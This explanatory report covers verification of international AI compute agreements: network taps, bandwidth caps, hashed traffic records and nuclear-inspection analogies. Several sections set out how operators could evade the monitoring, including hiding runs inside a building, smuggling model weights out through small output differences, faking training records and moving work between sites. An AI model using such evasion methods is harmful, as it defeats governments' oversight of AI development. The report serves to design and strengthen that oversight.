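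Real customer traffic may be much heavier because, according to *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, chatbot services often send each output token in a separate message with about 200 bytes of packaging. Operators could add this packaging outside the pod, where the cap doesn't apply, but a site-wide cap would have to allow for it.

The estimate also shows that the proposed caps may already be too tight. The 72 busy GPUs would use 1.4 megabytes per second, which exceeds the test's limit of 1 megabyte per second. That is also 11 times what Scher and Thiergart's cap allows for a pod of 128 chips, because their cap reflects the slower serving speeds of 2024. Compressing the text would help, but an agreement should probably let inspectors and operators revise the cap as serving gets faster.

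### Reinforcement learning under a cap

Sarbakysh and Moskvin didn't test reinforcement learning, and they warn that bandwidth caps may not stop it. Their warning seems justified, based on the numbers in earlier examples. A trainer with 200 H100s could learn from about 9 × 10¹¹ tokens of attempts in 100 days. That is about 104,000 tokens per second, or 0.2 megabytes per second, well under a cap of 1 megabyte per second. The pods that generate the attempts would send out text, just as they do when they serve customers.

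The cap would mainly slow the return of the updated model. In Fireworks AI's example, an average update is 20.3 gibibytes, which would take about six hours to send at 1 megabyte per second, compared with the 20 minutes between updates assumed earlier. The pods would generate attempts with an older version of the model, which might make the training less effective. Developers could also train only a small adapter, which takes less time to send. A cap that slows joint pre-training a hundredfold might therefore slow reinforcement learning by a factor of 18 or less, so an absence claim that relies on caps should cover only pre-training.

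### Recording the traffic instead

A bandwidth cap limits how much data crosses a boundary, whatever the data contain. To find out what the chips computed, inspectors need a record of the data. Baker and colleagues include network taps among six largely independent layers of verification. The others are security features built into AI chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Ideally, each layer could verify compliance alone, so a cheater would have to defeat all six. Whistleblower programs and interviews could start soon, but the layers that depend on hardware still have unsolved technical problems.

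One of those problems is where to put the taps. Links between chips carry terabytes per second and often use proprietary technology, so tapping them would mean redesigning some of the most advanced hardware in the building. Links between servers carry about 100 gigabytes per second. A tap there would fill a one-terabyte drive in ten seconds, so it could keep only random samples. The cables that connect a data center to the outside carry much less, but taps there can't record the traffic between chips inside.

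In their 2025 Oxford report, *Verification for International AI Governance*, Harack, Trager and colleagues deliberately assume that training across many sites loses almost no efficiency, so any agreement would have to cover small data centers too. They conclude that governments can't yet verify rules about what data centers compute, but probably could after a few years of serious work. In one of their two proposed systems, network hardware would commit the operator to a record of all traffic, and a neutral data center that both sides had inspected would check the records. They think the hardware could be ready after as little as several months of focused effort, but leave open the cost and difficulty of installing it at scale.

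### One request, from capture to check

The most detailed design for such a system is a working draft from MIRI, *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification* (Cankaya, 2026). It assumes that the operator and the verifier are rival governments with excellent hackers. Cankaya is also the lead author of *Fingerprinting*, which describes the tap in detail.

Suppose a customer sends a chatbot a question. The question enters a monitored group of chips through a tapped cable, and the answer leaves the same way. The tap divides the data into blocks without interpreting them and computes a hash of each one, a short string that changes completely if the data change and that nobody can turn back into the data. It sends only the hashes to the verifier, and a glass splitter in the fiber gives the operator an identical copy. Both sides store the hashes and record when they arrived.

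The operator keeps the original data and writes a manifest, which lists what each group of hashes represents. The operator has now committed to a record without revealing it. Weeks later, the verifier can pick the block with the customer's question, and the operator can't change the data without changing the hash.

When the verifier picks a block, the operator loads the data into an isolated set of computers in the same building. They confirm that the data match the hash and the manifest. Then they run the declared model on the question and compare the result with the recorded answer. If the two match, they can check whether the model and its use comply with the agreement.

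At least three sets of computers do this separately, one trusted by the operator, one by the verifier and one by a third party. They release a result only if their outputs match, and the result can be as short as a list of the hashes that passed.

If the operator can't produce data that match the hash, the check fails outright. If the model gives a different answer, the operator may have lied about the model, or there may have been a technical fault. If the three sets of computers disagree, they release nothing and the parties investigate. Cankaya leaves the investigation procedure for later, but whether the system works could depend on it, because an operator might otherwise cheat and blame every mismatch on a technical fault.

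An exact comparison requires details such as the chip type, the software versions, how the operator split the model among chips, and how many requests the chips processed together. Cankaya argues that only the last of these changes from moment to moment while a model is serving customers, so it is easy to log. A commenter on the draft accepted that serving is easier, but objected that exact repetition would be a huge burden for training because it would have to cover every piece of software in the process. The commenter also said that developers would move serious work to unmonitored chips. Google repeated individual steps of the Gemini 2.5 run exactly to find faulty chips, which is some evidence against the objection. But unlike most developers, Google controls its own chips and software.

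### What random checks can miss

Checking a sample is enough for many purposes. By the same formula as for pods, if 0.1 percent of records are false, 3,200 random checks have a 96 percent chance of finding at least one. A large data center needs no more checks than a small one, because the number of checks needed doesn't depend on how many records there are.

The result applies only to traffic that crosses a tap. A cluster training a model in secret could keep everything inside the building until it finished, so there would be no false record to find until then. *Fingerprinting* acknowledges that taps at the boundary stop the results from leaving but don't directly stop the secret work. To detect the work itself, inspectors would also need to account for the chips' time, for example by repeating the declared work and measuring how long it takes. Baker and colleagues warn that an operator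 could pad its declarations with calculations it never performed, and they consider useless extra steps in the code the hardest padding to detect.

Someone could also smuggle out the secret model a little at a time, hidden in ordinary answers. Repeated runs of a model can differ slightly, and a check that tolerates small differences can miss data hidden in them. *Fingerprinting* estimates the amount that could be hidden at roughly 0.1 bits per token. At that rate, 200,000 GPUs each producing 2,000 tokens per second could leak 40 megabits per second, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in under three days.

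Joint training through the same channel would be very slow. A full set of updates for a trillion-parameter model, at 4 bits each, would take about 28 hours to send. With ten-second steps, the site would train alone for about 10,000 steps between exchanges, ten times the 1,000 that noticeably worsened the larger models in *Factored Gossip DiLoCo*. Boundary taps may therefore be better at preventing multi-site training than at stopping a finished model from leaving the site. Repeating the recorded workloads exactly would close most of this channel, because data could no longer be hidden in small differences between the original and repeated results.

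To check a declared training run, inspectors could repeat the training between two saved states of the model and see whether they get the same result. Baker and colleagues list ways an operator could fake this, such as splicing together records of different runs or writing "training" code that copies in parameters calculated earlier. Inspectors can make faking harder by requiring random starting parameters and a random order for the training data. Requiring a random data order doesn't work for reinforcement learning, which generates its data during training.

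*OVIG* (2026) is a method for checking training that someone else has carried out. The trainer commits to its records before anyone chooses which intervals to check, so the trainer can't prepare only those intervals. But *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) points out that repeating parts of a run takes little compute but gives only statistical assurance.

A zero-knowledge proof would give stronger assurance. It proves mathematically that a computation was correct and reveals nothing else about the data. Cankaya cites a system that took 803 seconds on one A100 GPU to prove one pass through a 13-billion-parameter model. At that speed, 100 GPUs could produce about 11,000 proofs a day. If all of them passed, inspectors could be 95 percent confident that less than 0.028 percent of that day's requests broke the rules. Larger models would take more computation, and no one has yet found a way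 to reproduce the exact rounding errors of AI chips inside such a proof.

### Protecting both sides' secrets

An operator has good reason to worry that a rival's tap is a spying device. The splitter lets the operator check that everything the tap sends is a correct hash. The tap could still hide a message in the timing of its signals or in small changes in the light, so the operator's equipment receives the hashes and resends them on its own schedule. A second splitter lets the verifier check that the operator hasn't altered them.

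The operator could also cheat by hiding messages in the routing information attached to each packet of data, so the tap overwrites it. Some of the replacement values have to be random for security reasons, and whoever chose them could use them to send messages. Each side therefore commits to its own random number before either number is revealed, and the device combines the two. This design removes the need for a chip that both governments trust, which Cankaya considers close to impossible to build.

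The verifier's computers that check the records are a bigger risk because they handle the operator's customer data and model. Even a few leaked bits could matter. For example, one of these computers could send a one-bit signal by deliberately producing a wrong result to stop a release. Cankaya suggests agreeing in advance on how many such faults are acceptable.

The verifier would also like to use fast AI chips for the checks without having to trust them. In Cankaya's design, a small, simple computer gives the fast chips the customer's question but not the recorded answer, then compares their answer with the recorded one. A compromised chip can't fake a match because it never sees the recorded answer.

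Cankaya puts the checking computers in the operator's own building so that confidential data never leaves, even encrypted. Harack and colleagues prefer a neutral site, which leaves fewer rooms to guard but requires a secure way to move the data there. OVIG offers no privacy during disputes, so it would be a poor fit for rival governments.

### What exists and what it costs

According to Sarbakysh and Moskvin, the companies Ulyssean and Amodo have built prototype taps, and Amodo has also tried capping the traffic of individual server trays. Nobody seems to have built the complete tap that *Fingerprinting* describes. The paper's simulation of it in ordinary software handled only 39 megabits per second, though other researchers have built related devices for 100-gigabit lines. *Fingerprinting* estimates that a demonstration device would cost about as much as a small team of engineers for a few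 months.

Cankaya, in *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, estimates that the upfront cost of taps at a data center's boundary would be less than 0.01 percent of the cost of the data center, or under $1 million for a $10 billion site. Guarding the building and running the checks would cost extra. Cankaya's target for the whole system is below 10 percent of the cost of the monitored hardware, ideally below 1 percent. Taps on the links inside the data center would be harder to install and would probably have to be added in stages.

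Software that monitors traffic could be ready after a couple of person-weeks, but an operator could fool it. These systems have had little testing against attacks. Lucid Computing's *Building an adversarial testbed for AI verification in Europe* describes an 18-month project in which one team builds verification equipment and another tries to break it. One of the project's goals is to detect network traffic above an approved limit.

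### Joining records from several sites

Suppose two declared sites train a model together, and both have taps. An update that leaves site A should appear in A's outgoing records and in B's incoming records. If the hashes match, inspectors know, without reading the data, that it went from A to B. A commenter on Cankaya's draft suggested requiring such matches for all data that sites exchange during a training run.

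Both taps would have to divide the data into the same blocks, or the hashes wouldn't match. Cankaya's design leaves open how many packets each block should contain. Encryption could also change the data along the way, so the taps would have to be placed where the data are unencrypted, as *Fingerprinting* proposes. The tap in that design hashes only the contents of each packet, so changes to the packet's routing information wouldn't affect the hash.

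Outgoing data without a match may have gone to a customer, to storage or to an undeclared site. To tell which, inspectors could repeat the computation that produced it. Repeating the computation could even reveal a site they don't know about. In the earlier DiLoCo example, four sites end up with values of 1.7, 1.8, 1.8 and 1.9 for one parameter, which average 1.8. If the site that reached 1.7 is undeclared, the records of the other three give an average of 1.83, which doesn't match the 1.8 that the sites use next.

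The operator could try to credit the missing contribution to one of the declared sites, but inspectors who repeated that site's training would get a different result. Because the hidden site has to contribute regularly to be useful, inspectors might find the discrepancy after checking only a few exchanges. In Decoupled DiLoCo, a site can miss some exchanges, so inspectors would have to check more exchanges.

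Joined records would also show the size of the run. In the hypothetical six-site split of a Gemini-style run, each site stayed just below the EU threshold. If the records show that all six sites exchanged updates for the same model, inspectors can add up the sites' compute and compare the total with the threshold.

Low-communication training is easier to record than ordinary synchronous training, although it is harder to spot. With the earlier figures for a trillion-parameter model, a site using Decoupled DiLoCo sends about 180 terabytes a day, or 18 petabytes in a 100-day run. A synchronous run with ten-second steps would send about 17 petabytes every day. Because storing that much would be very expensive, Cankaya suggests sampling the fiber links at random, so the operator cannot predict which link the verifier will choose or when.

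Cankaya treats training across data centers as a tricky special case and expects that larger campuses will probably make it unnecessary for pre-training. That seems optimistic, because Google has trained frontier models across data centers since 2023, and an agreement that restricted large sites would give developers another reason to do so. Cankaya recommends starting with checks on models that serve customers and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

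Taps can't record traffic at a site that doesn't have them. Another commenter argued that the system needs at least trusted chip tracking, and Cankaya agreed but left the problem out of the design. If an undeclared site sends updates to a declared one, it can cause a mismatch that inspectors can find. If all the sites in a run are undeclared, they have no reason to exchange data with a monitored site, so the monitored sites' records will be complete and correct but won't reveal the run.

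## How nuclear inspectors deal with several facilities

Nuclear inspectors also have to draw conclusions about a whole country from visits to particular buildings, and they may not know about every building. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) checks whether countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons use their nuclear material only for peaceful purposes. For about 20 years, its inspectors mostly judged each facility separately. The agency changed its approach after missing a secret weapons program in Iraq.

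### Correct and complete declarations

A country that accepts comprehensive inspections has to declare all its nuclear material. Its declaration is correct if none of the declared material has gone into weapons, and complete if the country has no undeclared material or nuclear activities. Similarly, a developer's list of six sites is correct if it accurately describes the chips and jobs at all six, but incomplete if there is a seventh.

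Iraq had been a party to the Non-Proliferation Treaty since 1969. According to the IAEA Bulletin (1992), the agency's knowledge of Iraq's nuclear activities came from visits twice a year to the Tuwaitha research center. Iraq had declared two research reactors, a small fuel laboratory and a storage facility there, which took up little more than a quarter of the site. The weapons program became known in 1991.

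In the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, Laura Rockwood describes the flaw in safeguards, the agency's term for its checks. Inspectors looked for undeclared production at declared facilities, but not for undeclared material elsewhere in the country. Rockwood, who worked on the legal side of safeguards from 1985 to 2013, argues that the agency had always had the legal right to look elsewhere, because its agreements cover all of a country's nuclear material. The drafters had rejected a proposal to limit inspections to what a country reported. But the agency had few practical ways to use this right.

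The Additional Protocol of 1997 gave the International Atomic Energy Agency more information and access. Countries that accept the protocol also report on their nuclear research, the manufacture of nuclear equipment and certain exports. Inspectors can visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice, or two hours if they are already inspecting the same site. A country can ask to limit what inspectors see to protect commercial secrets, as long as the inspectors can still do their job. A similar agreement for AI could require developers to report chip orders, fiber contracts and payments to cloud companies, which might help inspectors find a site they have not visited.

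The agency also began to assess each country as a whole. According to its safeguards glossary (IAEA, 2022), analysts map the plausible ways a country could obtain material for a weapon. In one example, the country takes spent fuel from a declared facility, secretly extracts plutonium at another declared facility, and turns it into metal at an undeclared one. Reinforcement learning could be split in a similar way, with declared sites generating a model's attempts at tasks and a hidden site using those attempts to train it.

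If the IAEA finds no sign of diverted or undeclared material in a country that has accepted the protocol, it can conclude that all the country's nuclear material remains in peaceful use. It first did so in 1999. The agency calls this credible assurance and says absolute assurance is impossible. Rockwood gives the example of Iraq in 2003, when inspectors looked for signs of a renewed weapons program, found none and correctly concluded, with high confidence, that there wasn't one.

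This broader assessment can also reduce the number of inspections. If the agency is confident that a country has no secret plant for extracting plutonium, it can inspect some power reactors once a year instead of four times. Similarly, a reliable register of a developer's chips might justify fewer visits to its small sites.

In 2012, Russia and other governments objected to this approach, partly because they feared the agency would make political and subjective judgments about countries. The agency now tailors its inspections using a fixed list of six factors, such as a country's technical capabilities and its record of cooperation. AI developers would probably raise the same objection if inspectors used tips or intelligence to decide which sites to visit, so an AI agreement would need a similar list.

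### Borrowing

Even if a country declares every facility, it can deceive inspectors who visit them one after another. The IAEA calls one such method borrowing. Suppose a country declares 50 kilograms of plutonium at each of two plants but has secretly removed 8 kilograms, roughly enough for a nuclear weapon, from the first. Before inspectors visit the first plant on Monday, the country moves 8 kilograms there from the second, then returns them before the inspectors visit the second on Thursday. The inspectors count 100 kilograms, although the two plants hold only 92.

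The International Atomic Energy Agency uses simultaneous inspections, in which inspectors visit two or more facilities at the same time or within a short period. Counting the material at two plants on the same day can reveal a shortage that an operator might otherwise hide by moving material between them.

Chips would be harder to borrow than plutonium. Moving thousands of them takes time, and inspectors who record serial numbers would notice if the same chip turned up at two sites. A developer is more likely to move the training run, since it can reassign computing work between sites in minutes. It would do so to hide a run that shouldn't be there, whereas the country in the example borrows plutonium to hide that some is missing.

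Simultaneous inspections would still help, but "within a short period" would have to mean minutes instead of days. Even perfectly timed inspections wouldn't catch a developer that paused the training run at every site for a day.

The IAEA has another method that deals better with operators who pause hidden work during a visit. At fuel fabrication plants, operators submit data on their work to a secure electronic mailbox, typically every day, and inspectors arrive at random with little warning. Operators can't change the data they have already submitted to suit the visit. The IAEA says these random inspections can replace simultaneous ones at such plants. A developer could similarly submit an hourly list of the jobs at every site. If it paused a hidden run when inspectors arrived, the entries from earlier that day would still have to match the power and traffic records.

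### One gate at Votkinsk

In at least one case, inspectors learned a great deal by permanently watching a single facility. The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometers. The Soviet Union had assembled one of these missiles, the SS-20, at a plant in Votkinsk, where it still assembled the SS-25, a similar-looking missile that the treaty allowed. The second stage was 2.87 meters long on the SS-20 and 3.07 meters long on the SS-25, according to the history *INF Continuous Portal Monitoring Inspections*.

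The inspection rules reproduced in the US State Department's *Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty (INF Treaty)* let up to 30 American inspectors watch a Soviet missile plant day and night for as long as 13 years, but the inspectors couldn't go inside. The rules instead limited the plant's exits. Any vehicle that could hold an SS-20 missile had to leave through one gate with one road and one rail line. The plant could have at most two other exits, both with sensors, and aircraft could land there only in an emergency. Inspectors could weigh and measure every vehicle that left, and could open missile containers eight times a year. Soviet inspectors had similar rights at a former missile plant in Utah.

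Monitoring the gate was informative because an SS-20 was too large to leave the plant any other way and had to leave to be of any use. In *The INF Treaty*, a progress report, Lajoie, the head of the US inspection agency, described the missiles as "large systems" with "a very obvious physical signature". The inspectors also only had to determine whether this plant was still shipping SS-20s.

The inspectors at the gate couldn't tell whether another plant was making the missiles. Lajoie conceded that the one place where 30 Americans lived might not be the most likely place to cheat. The treaty therefore also relied on satellites and allowed each side 20 short-notice inspections a year at first, falling to 10. But those inspections covered only sites that the two governments had listed.

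The closest equivalent at a data center would be a network tap on a limited number of declared cables. Inspectors would first have to close off the other exits, as the designers of the Votkinsk system did. They would also have to search for storage drives, since a whole model can fit on one. Even then, the tap would show less than the gate did, because a missile has to leave the factory to threaten anyone, while a model can run on the chips that trained it without leaving the building.

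Once the host country of a short-notice inspection learned which site the inspectors had chosen, it had an hour to stop missiles from leaving. An hour's delay would be too long for a trillion-parameter training run, which could move to another site in that time over a 36-gigabit-per-second link. Inspectors would need a system that automatically preserved the records at every site before the operator learned of the visit.

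### What carries over to AI

Chips share some of the qualities that make it possible to monitor nuclear material and missiles. Harack and colleagues note that chips are physical objects, which makes them easier to control than data or algorithms. Inspectors can count them, and lists of chips and data centers could serve much the same purpose as nuclear inventories.

Computation is harder to monitor than nuclear activity because it leaves no material behind. Nuclear inspectors can take environmental samples, but a chip that trained a forbidden model yesterday looks the same today as one that answered customers' questions. Inspectors who arrive after a training run has ended therefore depend on records. For example, if a run takes 10 days and inspectors visit the site on one random day a year, they have about a 3 percent chance of arriving during the run. If reliable records last 90 days after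 the run, the chance of finding evidence rises to 27 percent. If the records last a year, one visit a year is enough to find it.

*How Should We “Inspect” Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) points out that the nerve agent sarin has no civilian use, while the same chips can train both medical models and cyberweapons. Uranium is a closer comparison because it also has civilian uses, but inspectors can measure how enriched it is. If a plant declares that it enriches uranium to no more than 5 percent, one sample above that level is strong evidence of a violation. Inspectors can't sample a training run this way, because what the chips do in any one second doesn't show how much computing came before or is happening elsewhere.

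The IAEA's rules for timing inspections would also need to change. They are based partly on how long a country would need to turn its nuclear material into weapon parts, which is 7 to 10 days for plutonium metal and 3 to 12 months for low-enriched uranium. AI inspectors could instead use the time a developer's chips would need to reach a compute threshold. They would have to calculate this time for all the developer's sites together, because 20 sites that would each need more than a year alone could reach the threshold together in about a month.

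Andersson Sundén and colleagues studied 99 compliance mechanisms in 33 arms control treaties. They found that international organizations use remote monitoring eight to nine times as often as countries that inspect each other directly. For AI, they recommend relying mainly on continuous monitoring of power, chip exports and cloud use, and sending inspectors when something looks wrong. The monitoring system should trigger some inspections automatically, because governments have tended not to request them when the suspected violator has a powerful ally. Hiring inspectors could also be a problem, because nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year and senior AI engineers may earn several times as much.

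### Four visits to 20 sites

If inspectors can't visit every site, they can choose some at random. When a developer has 20 known sites and inspectors visit four different ones, each site has a 20% chance of being visited. Inspectors need to both select something suspicious and identify it, and the IAEA distinguishes the chance of selecting it from the chance of identifying it after selecting it.

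If the run is at one site and inspectors always recognize it when they get there, their chance of finding it is 4 in 20, or 20 percent. If it is spread over five sites, they miss it only when all four visits go to the other 15. There are 4,845 ways to choose four sites from 20, and 1,365 of them avoid the run, so

chance of detection = 1 − 1,365 ÷ 4,845 ≈ 72%

If inspectors recognize the run only half the time when they visit a participating site, their chance of finding a run at one site falls to 10 percent. If the run uses five sites, they have a 28 percent chance of visiting none of them, a 47 percent chance of visiting one, a 22 percent chance of visiting two and a 3 percent chance of visiting three or more. Each visit to a participating site halves their chance of missing the run, so they miss it about 57 percent of the time and find it about 43 percent of the time.

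| Sites in the run | Found if inspectors always recognize it | Found if they recognize it half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 10% |
| 5 | 72% | 43% |
| 10 | 96% | 69% |
| 20 | 100% | 94% |

Spreading a run across several sites therefore makes inspectors more likely to encounter it. A developer that moves from one site to five gains only if the run becomes much harder to recognize. If inspectors would always have recognized it at a single site, their chance of recognizing it at each of the five has to fall below about 21 percent. That could happen, because one site's share of a large run may look just like a small permitted run.

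The IAEA uses a formula to decide how many items inspectors should check:

number of checks = *N* × (1 − *β*^(1/*D*)), rounded up

Here *N* is the number of items, *β* is the acceptable chance of missing a violation, and *D* is the smallest number of items a cheater would have to tamper with. To have a 90 percent chance of visiting a site used in the training run, inspectors would need to visit 18 of the 20 sites if the run could take place at a single site, but only eight if it needed at least five.

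Inspectors can use chip counts to work out how many sites a run would need. If no site has more than 5,000 H100s, the 29,000 needed for a 100-day run of 10²⁶ FLOP would have to be spread over at least six sites, and seven visits would be enough. Limiting the size of each site could therefore reduce the number of inspections, if inspectors can recognize each site's part in the run.

Inspectors have a harder time ruling out a training run when developers can spread it across several sites. If a run had to fit at one site and only three of the 20 were large enough, inspectors could rule it out by clearing those three. If it can be spread, they have to check all 20, because even a small site could host part of it. If inspectors recognize a participating site only half the time, they would have a 3 percent chance of missing a five-site run even after visiting all 20. The calculations also assume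 that the list of sites is complete. If all five sites are missing from it, inspectors won't find the run even by visiting every listed site.

### Training of unknown size

Inspectors may also find training without being able to tell how large the run is, as in the hypothetical split of a Gemini-style run over six sites. They can then neither prove that the site is part of a frontier run nor rule it out.

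Treating every such case as a violation would cause too many false alarms, because most large developers train permitted models all the time. Nuclear inspectors generally keep the risk of a false alarm to around 1 percent, because they have to investigate each one. It would be worse to treat all such cases as harmless, since a developer could then pass every inspection by keeping each site's share small.

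The IAEA can treat an unanswered question, or inspectors' failure to meet one of their objectives for whatever reason, as a possible anomaly. An AI agreement could likewise require the developer to show the run's total compute and identify every site that contributed, and count the inspected site as unresolved until it did. Inspectors would then need the right to visit the other sites at once, before the developer could move the work or change the records.
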